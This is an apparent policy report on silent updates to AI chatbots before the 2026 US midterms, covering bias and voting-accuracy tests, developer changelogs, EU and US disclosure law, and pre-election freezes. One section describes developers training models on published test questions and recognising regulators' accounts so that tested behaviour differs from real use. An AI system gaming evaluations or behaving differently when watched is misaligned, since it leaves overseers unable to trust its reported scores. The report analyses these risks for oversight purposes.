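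The results also depend on what counts as bias, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Both companies treat refusals as a fault, but Bernard doubts that declining to discuss politics is a sign of bias. Under these tests, a chatbot that refused every question about candidates in the last week of a campaign would score worse on refusals, although it would treat both parties the same.

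The largest gap in OpenAI's test is web search, which the company left out because it involves separate systems. The test could not have revealed that ChatGPT was citing the Ballot Brief, the one-man voter guide, before the midterms. Anthropic's results are also a poor guide to voting advice. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in 2025, but in October 2026 its successor, Grok 4.7, chose the Republican in 92% of its two-party picks. The change of model and the second test's use of web search may explain some of the difference, but writing balanced essays and recommending candidates are also different tasks, and doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

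Anthropic says it has reported a political bias assessment for every model since February 2025. In April 2026, it reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. These scores can go out of date between model releases because the company often revises Claude's system prompt and has found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

OpenAI has published less about individual updates. Its 2026 election statement refers to the 2025 evaluation but gives no new scores, and its report on the August update has no section on political bias. The "Bias" section of its GPT-5.5 Instant card is about whether the model treats users with male and female names differently. Outsiders cannot use these documents to check whether the August update moved ChatGPT to the left or right.

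### Voting facts, health and emergencies

Facts about voting should be easier to test than bias, since there is usually a right answer. Yet Anthropic's published election tests mostly measure other things. One test used roughly 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether Claude searched the web, but not whether its answer was correct. Another used 600 prompts to check whether Claude refused harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and helped with legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. These two tests would not necessarily catch a model that gives the wrong deadline for a mail ballot.

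OpenAI's election statement likewise describes its sources of voting information but doesn't report how often ChatGPT gets the facts right. The nearest figure comes from outsiders, who found potentially misleading errors in 5.9% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October 2026. That is close to the old version's error rate in the worked example.

State election officials, or the nonprofit Democracy Works, would be well placed to write a set of 1,000 questions. They could publish half and keep the rest secret so that developers couldn't train on those answers. They would also have to date every answer, because an old answer key would count correct answers as errors once a deadline had passed.

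Health has the best public test, HealthBench, which anyone can run. But even on this test, a model could score higher just by giving longer answers, which have more chances to satisfy the physicians' criteria, so OpenAI now deducts points for length. On HealthBench Professional, a version about clinicians' work, the penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The August GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 with answers that averaged 2,894 characters, so it lost about 2.6 points and ended at 54.0. GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 38.4 after the same adjustment, so most of the improvement was not due to length.

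A fixed public test also makes results comparable over time. GPT-5.5 Instant has the same HealthBench scores in OpenAI's May and August reports. But its score on the company's internal test for hateful content rose from 0.827 to 1.000 between the two, even though the August report lists the model's later revisions separately. OpenAI warns that it changes its policies, graders and data, and that readers should not generally compare scores from different reports. Scores on public tests can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores nearly three weeks after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly.

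OpenAI runs most of its tests for harmful content on the model alone, without the filters and other protections used in ChatGPT. This tests whether the model itself is safe, but a change to a filter or routing rule wouldn't affect the results, even if it changed the answers people in distress get. To catch such a change, OpenAI would have to run the same conversations through ChatGPT.

Public emergencies are the hardest to test for, and the August report has no section on them. Developers can't write the correct answers about an explosion that hasn't happened, but they can test what a chatbot does when it lacks the facts. They could invent a chemical accident, put reports of it on a simulated web, and ask for a way out of town in dozens of wordings. The chatbot should search, find that the police have closed a road, and not give a route from memory. If the old version did this in 98 of 100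 conversations and the new one in only 80, the developer would know before a real accident that the update needed more work.

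## What do developers disclose about updates, and what does the law require?

A test score is of little use to people who don't know which version of a system it describes. Developers publish long safety reports when they launch a model, but usually publish a few lines or nothing when they change it later. The laws on AI models rarely require them to tell the public more.

### Scoring nine developers on disclosure

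In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which has 29 questions about what each of nine developers makes public. They include whether the company keeps a changelog, how much notice it gives before it retires a model, and whether its safety report states which version was tested. Four separate questions cover seven hosts that run other companies' models.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest (23), followed by Cohere (22), Anthropic (20) and Google (18). xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek had 15 each, AI21 had 12 and Meta had 8. Six hosts got three points out of four, and Fireworks got two.

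The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer makes public | How many do |
|---|---|
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Changes in how an existing version behaves | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Which changes affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that software can read | 2 of 9 |
| Chatbot updates in the log for API customers | 1 of 7 |
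| The snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match an API answer to a safety report | 0 of 9 |

The third row is uncertain because the number of developers that record behavior changes is four in the paper's text but three in the score printed beside it. Two rows cover only seven companies because Cohere and AI21 have no comparable chatbot.

No second researcher scored the companies independently, so small differences in the totals mean little. The weighting is also debatable, since a long notice period can earn up to three points but naming the tested snapshot earns only one. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched documentation and archived pages for a counterexample to each one.

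A low score shows that the public can't see some information, not that the company behaved badly. Meta may keep excellent internal records of its updates, but the people who run a voter guide or a hospital can't use those records unless Meta shares them.

### Which system did the safety report describe?

To rely on a published safety result, an outsider has to connect the model available through the API to the version the developer tested and the content policy that applied to that version. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a chain of custody, a term for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. They could not complete the chain for any of the nine developers.

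Their main example is GPT-5, for which OpenAI published a 40-page safety report, or system card, with scores for how often the model's answers avoided unsafe content in various categories. An auditor might want to repeat one of those tests.

1. The card gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". These are names for product lines, and the models behind them can change.
2. The API offers a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't say whether this is the version OpenAI tested.
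3. OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service and aren't tied to a snapshot. The auditor can't tell which edition of the rules applied during the test.
4. OpenAI's terms restrict using its service to develop competing products, which could discourage some auditors from running the test at all.

If the auditor's score is lower than OpenAI's, the model may have become less safe, or the two may have tested different versions.

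Anthropic comes closest to reporting test results for the exact model it releases. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. However, some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the product customers use.

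Reviewers ran into the same problem when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that people with early access praised Astra for finding problems other models had missed, but complained that the models got stuck in loops, abandoned tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed.

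Sottiaux may well be right, but readers can't tell which reviews are out of date. If each early build had carried its own identifier, reviewers could have printed it, and anyone could have compared it with the released version's. Identifiers would also help outside safety testers, who often work before a launch, because a model that changes after passing their tests is no longer quite the one they tested.

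Published scores can also change after a launch. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said it might reverse this change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A spokesperson said that results vary by a few points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run", meaning the saved version of the weights, the software around it and chance. Developers therefore have a good reason to publish the checkpoint and scaffold with every score.

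### What a content hash can prove

Developers can identify models more precisely, as Replicate does with hashes, which are codes it calculates from each model's file. Changing even one number in a model will almost certainly change its hash. A hospital that has tested a model can still request the version with the same hash a year later.

This works best when the weights are public, because anyone can download the file, calculate its hash and confirm that it matches the label. With a closed model, only the developer has the file. OpenAI could print a hash in the GPT-5 system card and return the same hash with every API answer, but outsiders would have to trust that the server had used those weights.

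Publishing a hash of the weights would still have some value, because the company could not later pass off different weights as the originals to an inspector with access to the file. Some chips can also sign a record of the software they load, which could let an outsider check the hash without seeing the weights. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets customers verify that the model they receive is the one the developer evaluated.

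A hash of the weights also leaves out much of the deployed system. It would have stayed the same throughout Claude's routing and server faults in the summer of 2025. A useful identifier would also have to cover the system prompt, filters, search settings and serving software. It might change several times a day, so people would need a log of which changes mattered.

Until then, evaluators could make their own rough fingerprint of a model by recording its answers to a few near-tied prompts during testing. This method detects changes for about $2 a year. Anyone could repeat the prompts after launch to see whether the answers had shifted. A match would not prove that the system was identical, but a clear mismatch would be a reason to check the old score before relying on it.

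### Reading two companies' changelogs

On October 29, 2026, five days before the midterms, OpenAI changed GPT-6 for people who use ChatGPT for free, on the low-cost Go plan or without signing in. OpenAI wrote that the new version would give "more concise responses" and use less flattering language. Its entry is copied in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* by Releasebot, a service that collects companies' changelogs. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, the change affected only the backup model that takes over when a customer reaches a message limit.

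From this entry, the makers of a voter guide could have learned the date of the update, which readers it affected and roughly what to expect. They could have repeated their test questions that afternoon, using a free account. The entry should also have worried them, because a shorter answer about mail ballots might leave out the deadline.

But the entry omits the snapshot's name, any test results, and whether OpenAI retrained the model or edited its instructions. OpenAI disclosed more in August, when it moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna and reported that answers with factual errors were about 62% less common on an internal set of medical, legal and financial questions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). The guide's makers would have learned much more from a similar figure for voting questions in October than from the word "concise".

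They could also have missed the change by reading the wrong page. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT have entries for October 29 and 30, but these are about usage limits and switching between accounts. The August revision of GPT-5.6 Sol was missing from the other page, OpenAI's log for models. API customers have a third page, OpenAI's *Changelog*, which tags entries with the model and the part of the interface they concern. Anthropic also divides its records. Its *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and refer readers to other logs for the Claude apps and Claude Code.

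Inconsistent product names add to the confusion. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI calls the same model GPT-6 Astra in its Work and Codex products and GPT-6 Pro in ordinary chat. On October 16, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Pro now answered faster and used tools better. A customer who relied on Astra in Work or Codex could not tell from the announcement whether the underlying model had changed.

Even a dated entry may not show when the public could first read it. OpenAI's log also has an entry dated October 29 about changes to some default behaviors in its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Releasebot first recorded this entry on November 6, three days after the election, although it had recorded the entry about shorter answers on the day itself. Releasebot may have missed the Model Spec entry, or OpenAI may have added it late. A log that gave both the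 date of each change and the date its entry was published would show which happened.

The most relevant recent entry for a hospital is from November 24, when OpenAI announced versions of Astra and Sol set up for healthcare. They can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. A hospital can learn from the entry which interface to use and that web search must be on, but not which snapshot it would get, how often OpenAI will change the index or whether OpenAI will tell customers when it does. If OpenAI removed a drug guideline from the index, the tool's advice could change without an update to the model. The hospital should ask for a contract that specifies the snapshot, how often the index will change and whether it will be notified.

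Changelogs may also leave out bad news. The ChatGPT entry for the move to GPT-6 on October 7 describes diagrams, calculators and games. It doesn't mention that the new models did worse on some safety tests for teenagers, which OpenAI's own system card showed, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026).

Anthropic's log for the Claude apps mostly lists launches. The last model launch before the midterms was on October 7, when Anthropic's *Release notes* announced Claude Haiku 5.5 as its cheapest, fastest and most capable small model, for large volumes of routine work. The publisher of a voter guide could learn from this entry that a new model was available and might be worth testing, but not whether any voter's usual Claude model had changed or how Haiku 5.5 answered questions about elections.

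The log is even less help in explaining why Claude began to link to the Ballot Brief, the one-man voter guide. It has no entry about Claude's search tool between September 1 and the election. It records two other new models, on September 22 and 28, and either could have changed which sources Claude linked to.

In June, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to comply with US export controls. On July 1, the log announced that it was restoring access and linked to a statement, but the entry itself left out changes to how Fable 5 handled requests. *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a news digest from AInauten, reports that the model came back with stricter filters on programming and cybersecurity requests. The system reportedly sent requests it judged risky to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and this could also affect legitimate requests. A hospital's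 software team that read "restored" in the log might have assumed it was getting the June version back.

Anthropic publishes the text of system prompts, which most changelogs lack, so readers can compare versions line by line. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic removed a clarification about Donald Trump's presidency because the new model's training data already covered it, according to a summary on daily.dev. In August, Willison posted part of a prompt with instructions for how Claude should discuss the export controls, including to give a fair account without sharing personal opinions. Voters have a reason to care when these instructions change because they affect answers about politics.

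According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of Claude's system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions for chats with search turned on. Claude searched the web for more than 90% of Anthropic's test questions about the midterms, so it probably does not use the published prompt for most of its answers about voting.

### What the law requires when a model changes

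The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep the model's technical documentation up to date and supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Developers must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

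The Act doesn't set a number of days for reporting a change to a model. The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Before releasing one of the most powerful models, a signatory must write a report for the AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if something, such as further training or access to new tools, seriously undermines that explanation. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

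The Code mainly covers large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and the manipulation of large populations. A change that made a chatbot much better at manipulating voters could require a new report, but one that made it give the wrong registration deadline probably would not.

Under the Code, companies that build on a model can also request further information they need to understand it or meet their own legal duties, and a signatory should normally supply it within 14 days. A European supplier of hospital software could use this to ask about a new version, but only if it already knew the version existed.

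Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess at least once a year how their services might harm elections, public health and other public interests. They must also do so before deploying a function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation, partly into whether X had done this before adding Grok's functions to its platform. ChatGPT's duties under the Act begin in January 2027.

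An assessment before launch would help if OpenAI changed how ChatGPT searches for voting information. But the company would first decide whether the change was critical, and the public would wait a long time for the result because platforms publish their assessments only after an outside audit. The first group of platforms assessed their risks in 2023 and published the reports in late 2024.

The Commission's 2024 election guidelines under the same Act are the only rules here that depend on the date of an election. They suggest that platforms have extra safeguards in place one to six months before an electoral period and keep them for at least a month after the vote. For generative AI, they recommend election-focused testing before release, releasing new systems in stages, and warning users about possible errors. A company doesn't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission can ask it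 to show that its own measures are equally effective. The guidelines don't recommend freezing models or cover elections outside the EU.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It doesn't cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new covered model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as an event that could kill more than 50 people.

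New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A change that undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks | New assessment before release if the change is deliberate; report within five business days | AI Office |
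| Digital Services Act | A function likely to have a critical impact on public risks | Before deployment | Commission and national regulator; the public after an audit |
| EU election guidelines (not binding) | An election in the EU | Safeguards from one to six months before the electoral period until at least one month after the vote | The Commission, if it asks |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | The public |
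| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Before or at release | The public |

OpenAI's October 29 update shows that these rules leave much to the company's judgment. SB 53 would cover the updated GPT-6, with its shorter and less flattering answers, only if it came from a model above the computing threshold and OpenAI considered it substantially modified. Even then, the report would cover catastrophic risks, not the accuracy of answers about voting. In the EU, OpenAI would need to tell the AI Office about the update only if it affected the company's case that the model was safe enough.

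None of these laws treats the last week of a campaign differently from any other week. The crisis powers in Article 36 of the Digital Services Act apply in response to events, and whether the medical device rules cover a product depends on what it is for.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" are too vague for a developer to know when it must act. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

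- A **capability trigger** applies when a change moves benchmark scores beyond a threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or adds a dangerous ability. The developer must then evaluate the whole model again.
- A **drift trigger** applies when answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold. The developer must update its documentation.
- A **component trigger** applies when the developer changes a system prompt, classifier, search system, routing rule, tool, tokenizer or the amount of computing per answer. The developer must log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

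The proposal leaves the thresholds and the time limit open, so it is a design for a rule more than a finished one. Trying it on some earlier cases shows where it would help:

| Change | Capability | Drift | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Probably not | Probably | Not for the retraining |
| Claude's server faults, August 2025 | Probably not | Perhaps | No |
| GPT-5's refusals on two abortion pages, September 2025 | No | No | Only if a filter or prompt changed |
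| Democracy Works data in ChatGPT, October 2026 | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The component trigger helps voters and hospitals most because it applies without proof that a change had an effect. It would have covered the cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10, 2026, which was partly deliberate and partly accidental. OpenAI's model log recorded the cut only on February 4, along with the repair of the accidental part. With a seven-day limit on disclosure, customers would have known about the deliberate part by January 17 and might have spotted the accidental part sooner.

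However, a company can't log an accident it hasn't noticed. The drift trigger is meant to catch such accidents, but it works only if the faulty answers are common enough. GPT-5's new refusals affected two of AI Watchman's 3,121 pages, or 0.06%, and a trigger sensitive enough to detect that would go off constantly. To detect such changes, a regulator would need to set separate limits for subjects such as abortion or voting, as a good regression test does.

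The component list also omits the weights. Abraham and Bucknall cover retraining with the other two triggers, so a developer could retrain a model and disclose nothing if the results stayed below both thresholds. If OpenAI made the October 29 update by retraining, it might not have had to disclose it, even though a one-line edit to the system prompt would require disclosure. Adding weights to the list would close this gap.

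The duties also differ in who learns about a change. Under the drift trigger, the developer updates its documentation under the EU Code, but that documentation is mainly for the AI Office and companies that build on the model. Voters would see none of it unless the rule also required a public entry.

### Would the triggers cost too much?

Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object that thresholds and audits cost money and reduce their freedom to make changes. For two of the three triggers, the direct cost looks small. The software that deploys a change can write the log entry automatically. Running AI Watchman's full set of pages on GPT-5 after each of ten updates a year would cost about $2,000. A small company might find the legal work harder to afford than the tests, which is a reason to limit the rules to widely used models.

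Full re-evaluation takes much more effort, because it can involve outside experts and weeks of work, and it could delay urgent fixes. For example, a new filter against dangerous medicine doses would cause refusals, which might set off the capability trigger. The rule should therefore allow an emergency fix first and set a deadline for the evaluation afterward.

High costs would also tempt developers to split a large change into small ones that each stay below the threshold. As with medical devices, the remedy is to compare each version with the last fully evaluated one.

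### Tuning models to the tests

If a fixed set of questions determines whether a company must report a change, the company has a reason to train its model on those questions. The model's test results could then stay steady while its behavior elsewhere changed. Abraham and Bucknall accept that this would happen. They suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders ask secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

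Secret questions also make tuning easier to detect. Suppose a regulator randomly divides 1,000 equally difficult questions, publishing 500 and keeping 500 secret. If a model gets 98% of the published questions right but only 93% of the secret ones, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. The regulator would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model on the published questions.

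Keeping the questions secret is difficult because the developer's servers receive every prompt. A company that recognized the regulator's account could copy the questions or treat that account differently. Testers would have to use ordinary accounts and replace some questions after each round. The component trigger has less of this problem, since a company can't avoid logging a new filter by scoring well on a test. It could break the rule only by leaving out the entry, and monitoring by outsiders would help catch that.

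### Would disclosure help attackers?

A public log could be dangerous if it were too detailed. If an entry recorded that the developer had relaxed its filter for chemistry questions at 3 p.m., people who want to make a weapon would know when to try again. They could also use the exact wording of a filter's rules to work out how to get around it.

This is a good reason to leave out details but a weak one for keeping the whole change secret. The developer could publish the date, the part of the system affected and the general purpose, and give the rest to a regulator. SB 53 already has a similar compromise. Companies may redact their published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Changes to voting data or the length of medical answers would rarely need this protection.

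Developers could abuse the exception by calling every change a security matter. A time limit would make that harder. If entries became public after 90 days unless a regulator agreed to an extension, researchers could at least reconstruct what happened during a campaign.

### A safe harbor for outside testing

Disclosure is more useful when outsiders are free to check it, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly forbids it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI use broader language about competing products. DeepSeek, AI21 and Meta have no such terms, and all three scored below average on the scorecard, so the companies that publish the most also tend to restrict testing.

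Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbor, legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set time. They should give notice only after the test, because a developer that knew the date in advance could prepare.

The evidence that current terms stop public-interest research is limited. In the best-known case, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, which news reports linked partly to benchmarking, but OpenAI is a direct competitor. OpenAI and Google gave credits to the researchers who tracked their models during the 2024 election. Still, if a university team lost its account in the last week of October, it could not repeat its study later, and even a small chance of this might discourage researchers from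 starting.

Attackers could try to use the safe harbor too, by claiming that their attempts to get weapon instructions were research. The protection could automatically cover questions about voting, health and emergencies but require approval for tests of dangerous abilities. It should also protect only the testing, so anyone who misused the results would remain liable.

Once ChatGPT's duties under the Digital Services Act begin, approved researchers will also be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study risks to elections or public health in the EU. The data might include records of changes to ChatGPT's search function. Because a national regulator must first approve each request, the process is better suited to investigating an election afterward than to catching a bad update before people vote.

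## Would a freeze before an election do more good than harm?

Under the disclosure rules, a developer can change a chatbot on the morning of an election as long as it tells the right people. A freeze would prevent that. The simplest version would bar every change to a deployed system for a month before the vote. For the US midterms of November 3, 2026, it would have barred changes to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from October 4 until the polls closed.

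### What a month without changes would offer

People could test a frozen chatbot once and rely on the results until election day. If the makers of a voter guide had checked free ChatGPT's answers on October 5, they would have had to start again when its users began moving to GPT-6 on October 7, and again after the October 29 update. Under a freeze, they could have spent the month on harder questions. Election officials could have warned voters about the errors testers found, and the warnings would have stayed accurate.

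A freeze would also prevent updates from introducing faults just before an election, which happens even at careful companies. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of code changes at Amazon's streaming service Prime Video led to incidents that required a formal review. Chatbot updates may be more or less risky, but at the same rate, a developer that made twenty changes in October would have a 64% chance of at least one serious fault (1 − 0.95²⁰).

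Developers may not have time to undo a fault that appears in the last week before an election. OpenAI fully withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o about five days after it began releasing it. On the same schedule, a fault that began on Thursday, October 29, 2026, would have lasted until election day.

Developers might welcome a freeze because it would protect them from suspicion. Grok mostly picked Republicans and GPT mostly picked Democrats in the October tests, so either developer would have found it hard to prove that an edit in the final week was innocent. A freeze would also make outside monitoring more useful, because a confirmed alarm would be evidence that a company had broken its promise to change nothing, whereas at present it shows only that the company made a change it was free to make.

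A freeze would give researchers a single system to study. In 2024, OpenAI moved the gpt-4o alias to a new snapshot in the middle of Cen and colleagues' election study. But a 30-day freeze would not have prevented this, because the switch came about three days before it would have begun.

### Errors that a freeze would lock in

Chatbots still make many mistakes about voting, and a full freeze would preserve them. A freeze in October 2026 would have kept the Democracy Works voting data out of ChatGPT and prevented Google from fixing AI Mode's failure to say who won the 2020 election.

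New falsehoods also appear during the vote. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, gives the example of "Sharpiegate", a claim in 2020 that Arizona's scanners could not read ballots marked with Sharpie pens. A frozen chatbot with web search could find either the rumor or the officials' correction, because a freeze stops changes to the search tool but not to the web. However, the developer could not add a warning about the rumor. In *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, Harper (2024) wanted companies to be able to add such warnings quickly.

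Whether an update is worth the risk depends on what it does and how much time is left before the election. Suppose voters ask a chatbot 100,000 questions a day about voting, and 5.9% of its answers are wrong, which was the rate of misleading errors in the October study of seven chatbots. An update should reduce this to 5%, but it has a 5% chance of being faulty. If it is faulty, 30% of answers will be wrong until the developer restores the old version four days later.

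| Expected effect by election day | 30 days left | 3 days left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers avoided | 25,650 | 2,565 |
| Wrong answers added | 4,820 | 3,615 |

The update is clearly worth making with a month left, but with three days left it does more harm than good on average. The break-even point is between five and six days before the election. An update that only made answers shorter would prevent no errors about voting, so voters would bear the same risk for no benefit, however early it came. But if the chatbot were giving every Arizonan the wrong deadline, a correction would be worthwhile even on the last day. Apart from the 5.9%, these numbers are invented, but they suggest that a freeze makes most sense in the final days and for changes that voters don't need.

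A freeze also postpones some of the risk. Kurup and colleagues say that freezes at Prime Video prevent failures but delay new features, let changes pile up and require special handling for urgent updates. If thirty changes wait for the end of an election freeze and each has a 5% chance of being faulty, there is a 79% chance that at least one is. Releasing them one at a time would produce the same number of faults on average, but engineers could trace each fault more easily. Changes that each look beneficial alone can also cause problems together, as they did in the flattering version of GPT-4o, and thirty changes form 435 pairs. If they all went live on November 4, any faults would appear while officials were still counting votes.

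Developers might also rush to release models before the freeze. OpenAI could have launched GPT-6 on October 3 to avoid waiting until November. Voters would then have used a rushed model for a month, while OpenAI was not allowed to fix it.

### Late changes to voting machines

US election law already restricts late changes to voting machines. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems after accredited laboratories test them, and its *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* sets the rules for later changes. A change counts as minor only if it does not affect how the machine counts votes, among other conditions. A laboratory should be able to review a minor change in less than about 100 hours, and the EAC must still approve it in writing. A larger change needs tests of the new parts and regression tests of everything it affects. A manufacturer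 that installs an unapproved change can lose its certification.

The manual has an exception for elections that are too close to allow full testing:

1. The manufacturer applies together with the state's chief election official, at least five days before the election. They must show that officials cannot use the machine without the change.
2. The manufacturer submits the results of whatever testing the laboratory has managed to do.
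3. If the EAC agrees, it posts a public notice. Its permission expires 60 days after the election.
4. The manufacturer reports on how the machine performed within those 60 days, and still has to put the change through full testing.

The EAC has five business days to grant a request, so a manufacturer that applied on October 29, 2026, the last possible day, might not have heard until November 5, two days after the election. An exception for chatbots would need a much faster decision, but the public notice, the expiry date and the report afterward would suit them well.

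Some state rules also preserve evidence. Indiana's *Ind. Code § 3-11-15-54* (2026) prohibits changes to a voting system's software during an election or the official count that follows. The October 2024 text of Montana's *Vote-counting machine maintenance* (2024) barred patches for 30 days *after* a federal election. Such bans presumably help an expert who examines a machine after a failed audit, because the software is still the version that counted the votes. In Florida, local election supervisors must send the state a copy of the counting program within 24 hours of testing it, according to a text published by the Florida Senate. The EAC (2025) also lists the changes it has approved on a public web page. A chatbot developer could likewise keep a complete copy of every version that people used during voting, with or without a freeze.

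The comparison with voting machines is limited because they do one job, which officials can specify in advance, and don't need current news to do it. A chatbot needs current information about court rulings and closed polling places, and most of its users are asking about things other than the election. Even for voting machines, which are simpler, federal rules allow an urgent change shortly before an election.

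### The 90-day rule for voter rolls

States regularly clear their voter rolls of people who have died or moved. Under the U.S. Code, states must finish any systematic removal program at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. An eligible voter removed by mistake in October may not find out in time to fix the error.

The rule is narrower than a freeze. It stops states from removing voters by checking whole lists against other records, but states can still correct records and remove someone who has died or asked to leave the list. An equivalent rule for chatbots would bar broad changes, such as a new model, but let a developer correct a single wrong deadline.

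The exceptions have caused legal disputes. In 2024, the Justice Department sued Virginia over a removal program that it considered systematic and too close to the election. In a later case about Georgia's voter list, the department argued that the rule doesn't stop states from removing individuals flagged as potentially ineligible, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump DOJ doubles down on claim that states can purge voters*. On October 26, 2026, eight days before the midterms, the department updated its *NVRA List Maintenance Guidance* (2024), which now cites a September Supreme Court decision that allows individual inquiries during the 90 days. It is not obvious how to classify a list of names that a computer produces and officials then check one by one.

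A chatbot freeze would lead to the same arguments. A developer could retrain a model on better election data and call this a correction, even though the retraining might change the model's answers on every subject. Any exception should therefore specify which parts of the system the developer may change and for what purpose.

### Do freezes reduce failures?

Software companies have long frozen their code at busy times. Prime Video does so during large live events such as National Football League games. Meta limits changes around Black Friday because more people are using its services and fewer engineers are at work to fix them (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, 2024). *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes another large technology company, unnamed, that used to freeze its code over the holidays. The company's engineers write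 that this "lowered risk at the cost of developer productivity" and that the company has since moved toward managing risk more flexibly.

These are engineers' judgments about their own companies. A freeze almost by definition prevents failures caused by changes while it lasts. To learn whether it reduces failures overall, a company would have to compare similar periods with and without a freeze, including the weeks afterward, when it releases the delayed changes.

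The best-known research on software delivery casts doubt on the idea that slower releases are safer. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) found that the best software teams released changes quickly and also had stable systems, as measured by the share of changes that failed and the time teams took to recover. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by DORA's founders, reports that requiring approval from an outside body slowed teams down but was not correlated with the share of changes that failed (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

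But this is weak evidence against an election freeze. The findings are about how teams normally release and approve changes, not short freezes, and good engineers may be both fast and reliable without their speed causing the reliability. Quick recovery also depends on noticing the failure, and a wrong voting deadline is harder to notice than a broken checkout page because voters who are given it may never find out and complain.

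Meta has found a middle way. It gives each code change a risk score, based on things such as how many files it alters and how well its author knows them, and holds back only the riskiest changes. A manager can let an urgent one through. Abreu and colleagues used past changes to estimate how many severe faults this would catch. They compared the statistical model that Meta was using with a language model trained on earlier faults:

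| Share of changes held back | Severe faults caught by Meta's existing model | Severe faults caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (weekends) | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% (periods such as Black Friday) | 84.6% | about 89% |

Holding back a random share of changes would catch only the same share of faults, so the scores clearly help. But even when Meta holds back half of all changes, some severe faults get through.

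Kurup and colleagues had better results on a small set of 2,980 past changes at Prime Video. At the rates they report, their best model would flag about 43 of every 1,000 changes, including 39 of the 50 that caused incidents. A blanket freeze would stop all 50 but also block 950 harmless changes.

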